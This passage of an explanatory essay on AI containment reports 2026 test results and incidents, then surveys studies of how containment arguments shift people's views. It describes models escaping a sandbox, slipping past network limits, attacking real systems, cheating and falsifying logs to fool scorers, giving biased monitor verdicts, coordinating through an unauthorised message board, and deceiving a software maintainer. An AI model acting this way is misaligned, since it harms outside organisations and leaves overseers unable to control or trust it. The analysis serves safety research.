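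Twenty runs per model are too few to rank the models. The 95% interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of secret interference runs from about 34% to 74%, and a model that never secretly interfered in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to 16%. The researchers had also adjusted the scenario while trying it on particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a low rate for another model may only mean that they had not found the version in which it would interfere.

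Claude models did badly in a narrower test. Each had to judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. The other model had always refused on ethical grounds, so the correct answer was always no. When the prompt said that this answer would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When the prompt said that the wrong answer, instead of the correct one, would be used against the behaviour it described, the rate fell to 16.7%. With the first prompt, giving the model an explicit option to decline reduced wrong answers to 4.4%.

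The result matters for containment because developers use models to monitor other models. A monitor that changes its verdict depending on the consequences is unreliable, even if its reasons are good. The researchers chose subjects that Claude models often treat as morally important, so the much lower rates they found for other companies' models don't show that those models would be more reliable on other subjects.

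### An escape on request

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had escaped from a sandbox when a simulated user told it to. The company had decided not to release the model generally because of its skill at hacking. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model was supposed to be able to reach only a few approved services from inside the sandbox. The user told it to get out and find a way to contact the researcher running the test. The model gained broad access to the internet and emailed the researcher.

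The test measured ability, because the model was following an instruction. Its success showed that the containment could fail, but not that the model would have left on its own. The model then went beyond the instruction by posting details of its method on several websites that were hard to find but open to the public. Anthropic interpreted this as the model's attempt to demonstrate its success. The posts are evidence of recklessness, which could be dangerous in itself, but not evidence that the model was trying to escape its operators.

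The escape was also partial. The sandbox was separate from the computers running the model. To run independently of Anthropic, the model would have needed its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and it did not show that it could reach them. Outside testers found that it could escape sandboxes with known flaws or set-up mistakes, but it found no new flaw in a properly configured, up-to-date one. That limit may not apply to later models, since Anthropic has reported stronger overall hacking ability in Claude Mythos 5.1.

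Records from Mythos Preview's training are better evidence of what it did without being asked. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand sampled transcripts and found that the model occasionally got around network restrictions to download data that made its task easier. It tried in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, or roughly one attempt in five. A more able model that was no more inclined to try would get around the restrictions five times as often if it always succeeded. In every case Anthropic observed, the model used the access only to complete its task.

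### Breaking explicit rules

Researchers can use hacking tests to study whether models obey limits, because the tests come with rules about which systems a model may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers tests in which models had to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated network. AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the scope of the task or broke an explicit rule. Every model it tested cheated some of the time, without being prompted to. Some models considered in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

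More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less often, which suggests that training matters as well as ability. When AISI asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. That would make scheming less of a concern, but an operator still couldn't rely on a written rule to contain them.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did better than its predecessor in one simulation but worse than earlier OpenAI models in others. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that a simulation of 54,218 tasks produced 34 serious warnings about Astra's behaviour, about one in every 1,600 tasks, compared with 73 for its predecessor. But AISI found in its own simulations that Astra made more unauthorised attempts to tamper with software that other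 people rely on than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### When a model suspects a test

All these results are harder to interpret if the model can detect that it is being tested, because this could distort the answer to each question in a different way.

| Question | Tests that bear on it | What a model that suspects a test might do |
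|---|---|---|
| Can it cross the limit? | The requested escape and the outside testers' sandboxes | Hold back, so that it seems less able |
| Does it do so unasked? | Shutdown without an instruction, the blackmail scenario and the training records | Behave well because people are watching, or treat the situation as a puzzle to solve |
| Does it do so when forbidden? | Shutdown with an instruction, the experiment the agent had objected to and AISI's hacking tests | Obey only while it expects checks, or take the rule to be part of the puzzle |

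A model may detect that it could be in a test without mentioning this. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found signs that it had detected a possible test in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. Suppose a model never breaks the limit when it detects a possible test, and otherwise breaks it as often as in real use. Its true rate is then about 1.4 times the measured rate if it detects 29% of tests, and 20 times if it detects 95%. The calculation assumes that researchers can identify every such case, which is doubtful with such a new method.

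Anthropic also suppressed the internal patterns associated with test awareness in an earlier version of the model. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model became more willing to help people with harmful requests. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. This is some reassurance that the model's good behaviour wasn't just a result of recognising tests, provided that the researchers suppressed the right patterns.

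Models that suspect they are being tested don't always behave better. In the DeepMind team's shutdown test, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote that the real puzzle might be to finish the maths despite the shutdown. In the scenario with the disputed experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in a test. Lynch and colleagues report that it interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. With so few runs, the difference could easily be chance.

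Some behaviour is also too rare for a short test to catch. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for 24 hours before allowing its staff to use the model widely, but the most worrying behaviour emerged only during that wider use. Anthropic's automated tests did not imitate very long sessions well, and the behaviour was uncommon even in sessions of that length. If a model does something once in 10,000 sessions, 1,000 perfectly realistic tests have only about a 10% chance of revealing it.

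## Boundary crossings at AI companies in 2026

Short tests can miss rare behaviour, and in 2026 several organisations discovered some by accident. AI models got into real computers they were not meant to access, and the people running the models sometimes took weeks or months to notice. The serious cases all happened during tests of how well models could hack, with the usual safeguards switched off, so they are poor evidence of how often models misbehave in ordinary use. But nobody staged them, so the main objection to the blackmail and shutdown experiments does not apply.

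### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The best-known case began with ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran each copy of a model, or agent, in a sandbox with no direct internet access and intended the agents to work separately. But the agents could install software from a shared internal service that was connected to the internet.

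Agents had begun to misuse this service in May, during training. According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent needed online files for a spreadsheet task but couldn't open them, so it tried and failed to get online through the service. Four days later another agent left a note there asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board.

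| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Got onto the internet and exchanged notes | An internal team saw an agent doing this |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the software service | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym, but advised that the run could continue |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and resumed testing |
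| July 8–13 | Got online again and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on July 16 |
| July 19–21 | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI began stopping the test, made the link to Hugging Face on July 20 and disclosed it the next day |

OpenAI made the link 55 days after its agents first got unintended internet access. The responders on June 27 had worked out that agents were using the service as a message board, but the leaders who handled the July 5 alert didn't know this. On July 17, after hearing about the intrusion, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether it had affected OpenAI's data.

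The case for containment rests partly on the hope that operators who notice a failed escape attempt will shut the system down for good. OpenAI instead repaired the service and restarted its tests on July 7, and agents were back online by a different route the next day. Some of these agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first message board existed.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. By July 25 it had stopped all use of the model mainly responsible, an internal research prototype. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes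 that the alarm is false. Under that rule, an alert as serious as the one on June 27 should have stopped the run.

### Why the agents did it

OpenAI identified four causes: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

Agents persisted with tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Some of the unsolved tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw that the agent was supposed to use. An agent that keeps trying such a task can finish it only by illegitimate means.

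Training had also rewarded cheating. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program got hold of the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. OpenAI found that similar attempts became more common as training went on.

One agent in the account wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, and that its instructions covered only the assigned target. It paused. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated the message as authorisation and carried on. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

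Three outside investigators checked part of this by spending six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. Two were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the board in under a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

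OpenAI (2026) first said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions, but METR found that they did it mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym, and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags without the attack.

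The agents targeted the process that judged their work, so hiding the answers better might not have stopped them. Babcock and colleagues had warned that an air gap does not protect this process. The agents tried to alter the programs they were supposed to attack, the scorer and the records of their own actions. METR found falsified entries in at least 7% of the transcripts it examined, though all the ones it found were small trials. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary that agents seldom seemed to want to deceive humans. This is somewhat reassuring, but a falsified record that gets past a scorer could also mislead a person who relies on it.

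Most agents that joined the attack knew it was outside their task. According to METR, they joined because they believed the group's research would be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents that had been using the board for some hours beforehand, more than 90% soon took part. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. The agents were therefore only partly pursuing their assigned tasks.

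The investigation had limits. The three researchers could not question the main model, and they relied on error-prone AI agents to read most of the transcripts. They looked almost entirely at the week ending July 13, so they did not examine how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the text.

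### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

An outside company had built the exercises. In each one, the model had to break into a fictional network and find a flag. The prompts said that the network was a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where the model could look. The internet connection was actually open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

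Three models took part, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company instead, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised in all four runs that the system was real but never stopped for that reason, and in two it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

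Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. It had reasoned early on that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

The newest, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 outside targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped later in the run, after concluding that the company was real.

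Anthropic thought this pattern was consistent with newer models behaving better, but warned against drawing firm conclusions. The models faced different exercises, and the evidence that a target was real may have been much clearer in some exercises than in others.

Nobody noticed the three cases at the time. Anthropic found them on July 24, about three months after the earliest, and the two organisations it could reach had not detected anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, which the July search had not found and staff discovered in August while preparing transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

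The rate of 1 in 23,500 therefore describes only the runs in the first search. Applying it to other tests would also be a mistake, because four of the six runs came from a single exercise with an unlucky name.

Anthropic denies that any of these incidents was a deliberate escape. Its models went through a connection that was already open, whereas OpenAI's agents had exploited previously unknown flaws to get out. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, so the models had some reason to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. They also kept looking for the flag they had been assigned, and Anthropic saw no sign that they had goals of their own or tried to copy themselves elsewhere.

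These are good reasons for not calling the incidents escapes, but they don't excuse what the models did next. A tester who reaches a real target by mistake should stop on discovering that it is real, but Opus 4.7 carried on. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning, which let them explain away evidence that their targets were real, and their recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the recklessness of Mythos 5 concerned the company most.

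The false statement in the prompt probably made things worse, because it gave the models a reason to discount evidence that contradicted it. Anthropic now asks testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because an instruction still applies even if someone misconfigures the network. It also asks them to confirm that each task has a solution and to monitor runs as they happen.

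To test one possible cause, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its real training tasks that a model could cheat on. In simulations, the trained model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. This before-and-after comparison is better evidence of cause than anything in the incident reports. It shows that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but not that it caused these incidents. All the tasks in the experiment were flawed, whereas Anthropic's review that spring had flagged just over 10% of the tasks in its normal training.

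### Agents with permission to go online

In August the UK's AISI reported a case in which testers had given agents internet access to download tools for a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers had not told the agents to avoid deceiving real people, because such an instruction hadn't previously seemed necessary.

Between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Agents running Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

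AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. They found no evidence of real-world harm, but AISI admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. Errors in the prompts for some runs led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable within the rules. These errors don't fully explain the misbehavior, because it also occurred in some runs where agents had everything they needed.

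A rate of 10 in 122 is about 1,900 times the rate that Anthropic first reported. Much of the gap must come from the set-up. AISI's agents had permission to go online, AISI's count included less serious actions, and some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Both sets of tests included Mythos 5, so neither rate can be a fixed property of the model.

Milder cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that ran commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed restrictions on data and evaded limits on their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police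 department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description.

Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents. It briefed the White House, notified the agencies and restricted some kinds of internet access during testing. Haiku needed only access to a web form to send a false tip, not hacking skill, so a stronger sandbox would have helped only if it also blocked access to the web.

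### Which cases were escapes

| Case | Did a model break a technical barrier? | Did it misuse access that people had allowed? | Did it persuade anyone to release it? | Did it depart from what its designers intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Yes, through unknown software flaws | Yes, agents turned a software service into a message board | No | Yes, agents tried to cheat and some abandoned their own tasks |
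| Anthropic's four incidents | No, the connection was open by mistake | No, nobody had meant to allow the access | No | Partly, models sought the assigned flag but attacked real systems |
| AISI's test | No | Yes, agents targeted real people online | No, though an agent pressed an outside maintainer to approve code | Yes, agents used deception to complete the exercise |
| Anthropic's October cases | In a minor way, by evading limits on a web tool | Yes, for example by submitting forms | No | Yes, models usually worked around a restriction or acted on a real site when they should not have |

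Only the OpenAI case is clearly an escape in the literal sense. Unlike Mythos Preview's escape, which Anthropic had asked it to attempt, it happened without any instruction to leave the sandbox. All four cases had unwanted effects on outside systems, whether or not they count as escapes.

### The older predictions

No AI in these incidents talked a gatekeeper into letting it out, as the AI does in the classic story. Software flaws let OpenAI's agents out, a misunderstanding left Anthropic's connection open, and AISI provided access on purpose. The person most like a gatekeeper was the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to pressure, and who refused. A single refusal is weak evidence about how well people resist persuasion, and most of the agents didn't need to persuade anyone because they had easier routes.

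Some less dramatic warnings were more accurate. The message board was a storage channel of the kind Lampson described in 1973. Babcock and colleagues were also right to doubt sandboxing products and builders who test their own sandboxes, since OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the agents broke out of it.

The evidence on sub-goals is mixed. Some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group, as Omohundro's argument about acquiring resources would suggest. But others crashed or ended their own runs to help the group, which is the opposite of self-preservation. Bostrom's point about copies with the same goals fits that behaviour better. The agents' training offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams, and believes that the unauthorised communication began when agents applied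 that training where they shouldn't have.

OpenAI's later tests largely support LeCun's view that the incidents were preventable. When the company ran its models with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. It also found that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This retrospective test may make the monitor look better than it is, because OpenAI had been improving its monitoring for this kind of behaviour.

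The transcripts contradict LeCun's other claim, that the agents only did as they were asked. Several agents wrote that the attack was outside their instructions and then joined it. They knowingly broke the rules to satisfy a scorer, which is much closer to Christiano's worry about training for high scores. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

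People regained control each time, but not always because they intervened. In the Hugging Face attack, all the main coordinators that METR identified had stopped by the morning of July 12, when many runs ended at once for reasons it couldn't determine. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access the next day. Anthropic's runs had finished long before anyone knew of a problem. AISI acted quickly once it had an alert, but by then its agents had been misbehaving for up to three days.

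### Current systems and superintelligence

The Hugging Face case refutes the modest claim for one sandbox, because OpenAI's did not contain those models that summer. More generally, it shows that existing systems can get through real barriers without being told to, at least when they have a very hard task, a lot of computing time and few safeguards. A sceptic could still have called this possibility speculation in May 2026.

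These failures don't prove the strong claim, which is about every usable box, because people could have built better boxes. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, and OpenAI had left its monitors switched off for the test. A pessimist can fairly reply that companies with strong reasons to be careful still used boxes with these weaknesses.

The recoveries are also inconclusive evidence about whether people could stop a superintelligence. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the attacks ended once people stopped the runs and removed the access the agents had gained. A system that wanted to stay free might have copied itself elsewhere or waited until nobody could stop it. METR's investigation did not cover whether these agents would have done anything more harmful in other circumstances.

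METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but asked for only minor changes.

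If the risk is low mainly because models have limited capabilities, it will rise as they improve unless something else improves too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after METR had been given much wider access, agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models had been low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

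## How these arguments change people's confidence

A few researchers have measured how often arguments about containment change people's minds, though most asked about a broader danger, such as the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. In these studies, people who already knew the arguments hardly changed their views, even after weeks of discussion, while many newcomers changed theirs after a single evening.

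### Eight weeks of disagreement

The most thorough study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran it in April and May 2023. Rosenberg and Karger published a journal article about it, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in December 2025.

The institute recruited eleven sceptics and eleven people worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests, and all the worried participants were experts in relevant fields. For eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

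Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's went from 25% to 20%. The worried group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 167 times at the end.

The arguments may not have caused even the five-point fall. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

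Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the deadlock. They also agreed about a good deal. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe damage to humanity within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%.

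The worried participants and the sceptics disagreed mostly about speed. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median worried participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, which would include most accounts of how an AI might escape. The worried group had in mind the large mammals that died out after humans arrived.

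The institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the results don't show how an undecided person would respond. The results are also just a rough guide to sceptics and worried experts in general, because only 22 people took part.

### The question about replication and shutdown

The institute asked participants to look for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as replicating itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics said that real demonstrations would change their minds more than theory would. The worried participants said they would worry less if AI progressed for years without such a finding.

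Even so, the institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. Mathematically, a small average change is to be expected even for such an important question, because people's current estimates already take into account the answers they think likely.

The institute gives the example of a worried person who puts the risk at 25% and thinks some reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, their estimate rises to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates average 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%, which is where the person started. The event could therefore change this person's mind a lot, but they can't expect in advance to end up less worried.

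The same is true of the gap in confidence between two people. If they agree on how likely each answer is, and one stays more worried than the other whatever the answer, the average future gap equals the present one. The gap can shrink on average only if they disagree about how likely the answers are.

The events of 2026 bear on the crux but don't clearly settle it. Models resisted shutdown in tests and broke out of a real sandbox without being asked to, but people regained control each time, and Anthropic saw no sign of its models trying to copy themselves. METR's best guess was that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, which would be odd if METR had found models that could survive and spread by themselves.

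The exact criteria matter too. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought one criterion was much harder than the others for frontier models designed for specialised hardware, and would take a team of human engineers to meet. If so, models might do most of what alarms people for some time before they meet that criterion.

The published results can't show whether the incidents changed either group's confidence, since the journal article came out seven months before OpenAI's disclosure. From what the participants said, the sceptics should have changed their views more, because the incidents were real demonstrations of something the worried group already expected. But a sceptic can explain them away, as LeCun did when he blamed leaky sandboxes.

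Both groups also named a highly informative crux in whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thought people would probably take such a change as a sign that surprising new information had emerged, though they might also be deferring to their friends. If everyone waits for their peers to change their minds first, a group could hold its position long after its members have privately begun to doubt it.

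### An evening at Harvard

An event at Harvard University in March 2026 had a larger effect in about an hour (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, both raising counterarguments and drawing out his case, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

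Attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies proceeded largely unimpeded. They answered before the talk and again after the questions. Among the 89 people whose two answers could be matched, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 left them unchanged.

The effect depended heavily on how much people said they had already heard about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

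| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This pattern is consistent with the adversarial collaboration, where nearly all the participants were experts or practised forecasters. An argument is more likely to change the mind of someone hearing it for the first time than of someone who has thought about it for years. The groups' estimates were similar before the event and differed afterwards, so the newcomers hadn't simply started lower and caught up.

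The result for experts is weak. Only two of the ten changed their answer. None moved up, but with a sample this small, the true rate could still be nearly 30%. If experts were as likely to move up as the people who had heard a great deal, there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten would.

Soares co-wrote the study and was also the speaker whose persuasiveness it measured, and Kestin moderated the conversation. The survey was anonymous and they published its limits, but a study by outsiders would be more convincing. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted even a week. Some attendees may also have felt pressure to give higher answers after an hour with a speaker who was sure of the danger.

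The audience was also unusual in that its initial estimates were far higher than those of AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. Forty people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the mean increase among everyone who answered it was about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. People also rated their prior familiarity only after the event, when a surprising argument might have convinced some of them that they had known less than they thought.

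### Belief and certainty

Kestin and Soares also asked people how confident they were in their estimates. On a scale from 1 to 5, mean confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02, and the share who were very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. Newcomers' confidence rose most, by 0.8 points.

Two people can make the same estimate but differ in how confident they should be in it. Suppose both think there is a 50% chance that a certain kind of sandbox will hold in its next test. One has seen two tests with one success, and the other has seen 100 tests with 50 successes. If each uses the success rate so far, one more success raises the first person's estimate to 67% and the second person's to 50.5%. The second person had much better grounds for keeping the original estimate because it was based on more tests.

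The newcomers at Harvard had heard about an hour of argument, mostly from one person. They may have become more confident because they understood the question better, as Kestin and Soares interpret it. But a fluent case for one side can also make people feel surer than the evidence justifies, and the survey results don't show which explanation is right. People whose estimates rose also tended to gain confidence, though the correlation was modest, at 0.29.

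In the adversarial collaboration, participants barely changed their estimates, but many stressed that they had no confident predictions about the distant future. People who feel quite unsure can therefore still hold to their estimates. They may see no reason to prefer a different number, or the arguments may not have addressed what they are unsure about.

### Short readings and debate votes

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) tested whether a short text could change experts' views. Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in AI. They rated their agreement with nine statements, read a randomly assigned passage for a few minutes and rated the statements again. Three of the four passages warned about AI or other dangerous technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news story that mentioned neither superhuman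 AI nor extinction.

Concern rose slightly after people read the passages, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the news story had much the same effect as the warnings. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, or about 22 per passage if they dropped out evenly, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate difference.

Before the reading, 35% of the experts in Field's survey agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Agreement was 15% among those who knew the term "scalable oversight", which refers to ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and 41% among the rest. Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not having read the safety literature.

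Field's explanation may be true, but the survey is weak evidence for it. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, which would produce the same pattern. The correlations were also small. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the sub-goal argument, correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, which explains only about 5% of the variation in that view. The adversarial collaboration also counts against a simple version of Field's explanation, since its sceptics stayed sceptical after learning the arguments well enough to summarise them.

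Organisers of public debates sometimes measure persuasion more crudely, by having the audience vote before and after and declaring the side that gained support the winner. Suppose that in an audience of 1,000, support for the claim that nobody can contain a superintelligence falls from 60% to 57%. That could mean that 30 people changed their minds, or that 230 switched one way and 200 the other. At Harvard, matching each person's answers showed that 29 had moved up and 6 down, which could not have been learned from the totals alone.

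A yes-or-no vote also misses most changes of confidence. Someone whose confidence falls from 90% to 55% votes the same way both times, while someone who moves only from 51% to 49% is counted as having changed their mind. If people arrive late or leave early, the result can change even if nobody's opinion does.

### What AI-box players came to believe

The gatekeepers in two of Tuxedage's games estimated the AI's chances before and after playing. Tuxedage recorded that both gatekeepers won but rated the AI's chances higher afterwards.

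| Question | Alexei | The anonymous gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game: will Tuxedage beat you? | 2% | Under 1% |
| After the game: would Tuxedage beat an average person? | 80% | 90% |
| Would a real oracle AI beat you? | 99% before, over 99.9% after | 50% before, over 80% after |
| Will people build human-level AI this century? | 80% before and after | 5–10% before and after |

The first two rows are about different gatekeepers, so they don't measure a change from 2% to 80%. But Alexei said he was now much more confident that a good AI player could win. He had expected an easy game because he couldn't think of any argument that would persuade him, and decided afterwards that this was a terrible way to estimate the odds.

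A gatekeeper who expects to win easily and then nearly loses has reason to become less confident, even after winning. Both gatekeepers reported coming close to giving in. Their answers about when people would build human-level AI didn't change, which is some evidence that they were responding to what the game had tested and were not just more alarmed about AI in general.

The anonymous gatekeeper's answer about a real oracle is more interesting than Alexei's, because Alexei's estimate had little room to change. The anonymous gatekeeper went from 50% to 80%, which multiplies the odds by four. That is a reasonable change for someone who had just watched a human player come close, though both gatekeepers' figures are guesses about an opponent nobody has met.

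Tuxedage was less sure what the games had changed. The gatekeepers had paid to play, so they might have been justifying spending the money. They had also believed from the start that they could lose to a real AI, whereas Yudkowsky had looked for opponents who did not believe this.

Gatekeepers who lose don't always turn against boxing either. One who released the AI later wrote that they still favoured boxing where it made sense and saw no sign that Yudkowsky had an argument against it that would convince everyone. Someone can learn that they are persuadable and still support containment, concluding that a laboratory needs several gatekeepers or better technical barriers.

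### One guest who changed his mind

People sometimes change their minds during recorded debates. In Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* (2025), mathematics student Liam Robins raised his estimate of the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe from 3% to 8%.

Robins worked through a series of questions about AI and arrived at 38%. He then cut this to 3% for three outside reasons: earlier predictions of doom had failed, superforecasters expected things to go well, and insiders and government officials seemed unconcerned. The host challenged the idea that insiders knew something reassuring, and Robins then raised his estimate to 8%. His first adjustment divided the odds by about 20 and the revised one by about 7, so he still gave the outside reasons a great deal of weight, but much less than before.

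Much of the argument before the final jump was therefore about whose judgement to trust rather than what an AI could do. The adversarial collaboration was similar, in that people expected their peers' opinions to matter a great deal.

This is a single case, and the host called the change one of the biggest he had seen on the show. The show exists to raise awareness of extinction from AI, so its makers have a reason to publicise this episode. The episode shows that an argument can change a thoughtful person's estimate within an hour, but not how often that happens.

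### How much a broken proposal should count

Seeing someone break a proposed box can make containment look hopeless. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, can show how much that failure should change a person's confidence. Suppose a person initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a robust box exists, meaning a usable design that would hold a very capable system. Most casual proposals will fail even if such a design exists, because most people won't think of it. Suppose critics break 85% of them if a robust box exists and 95% if none does.

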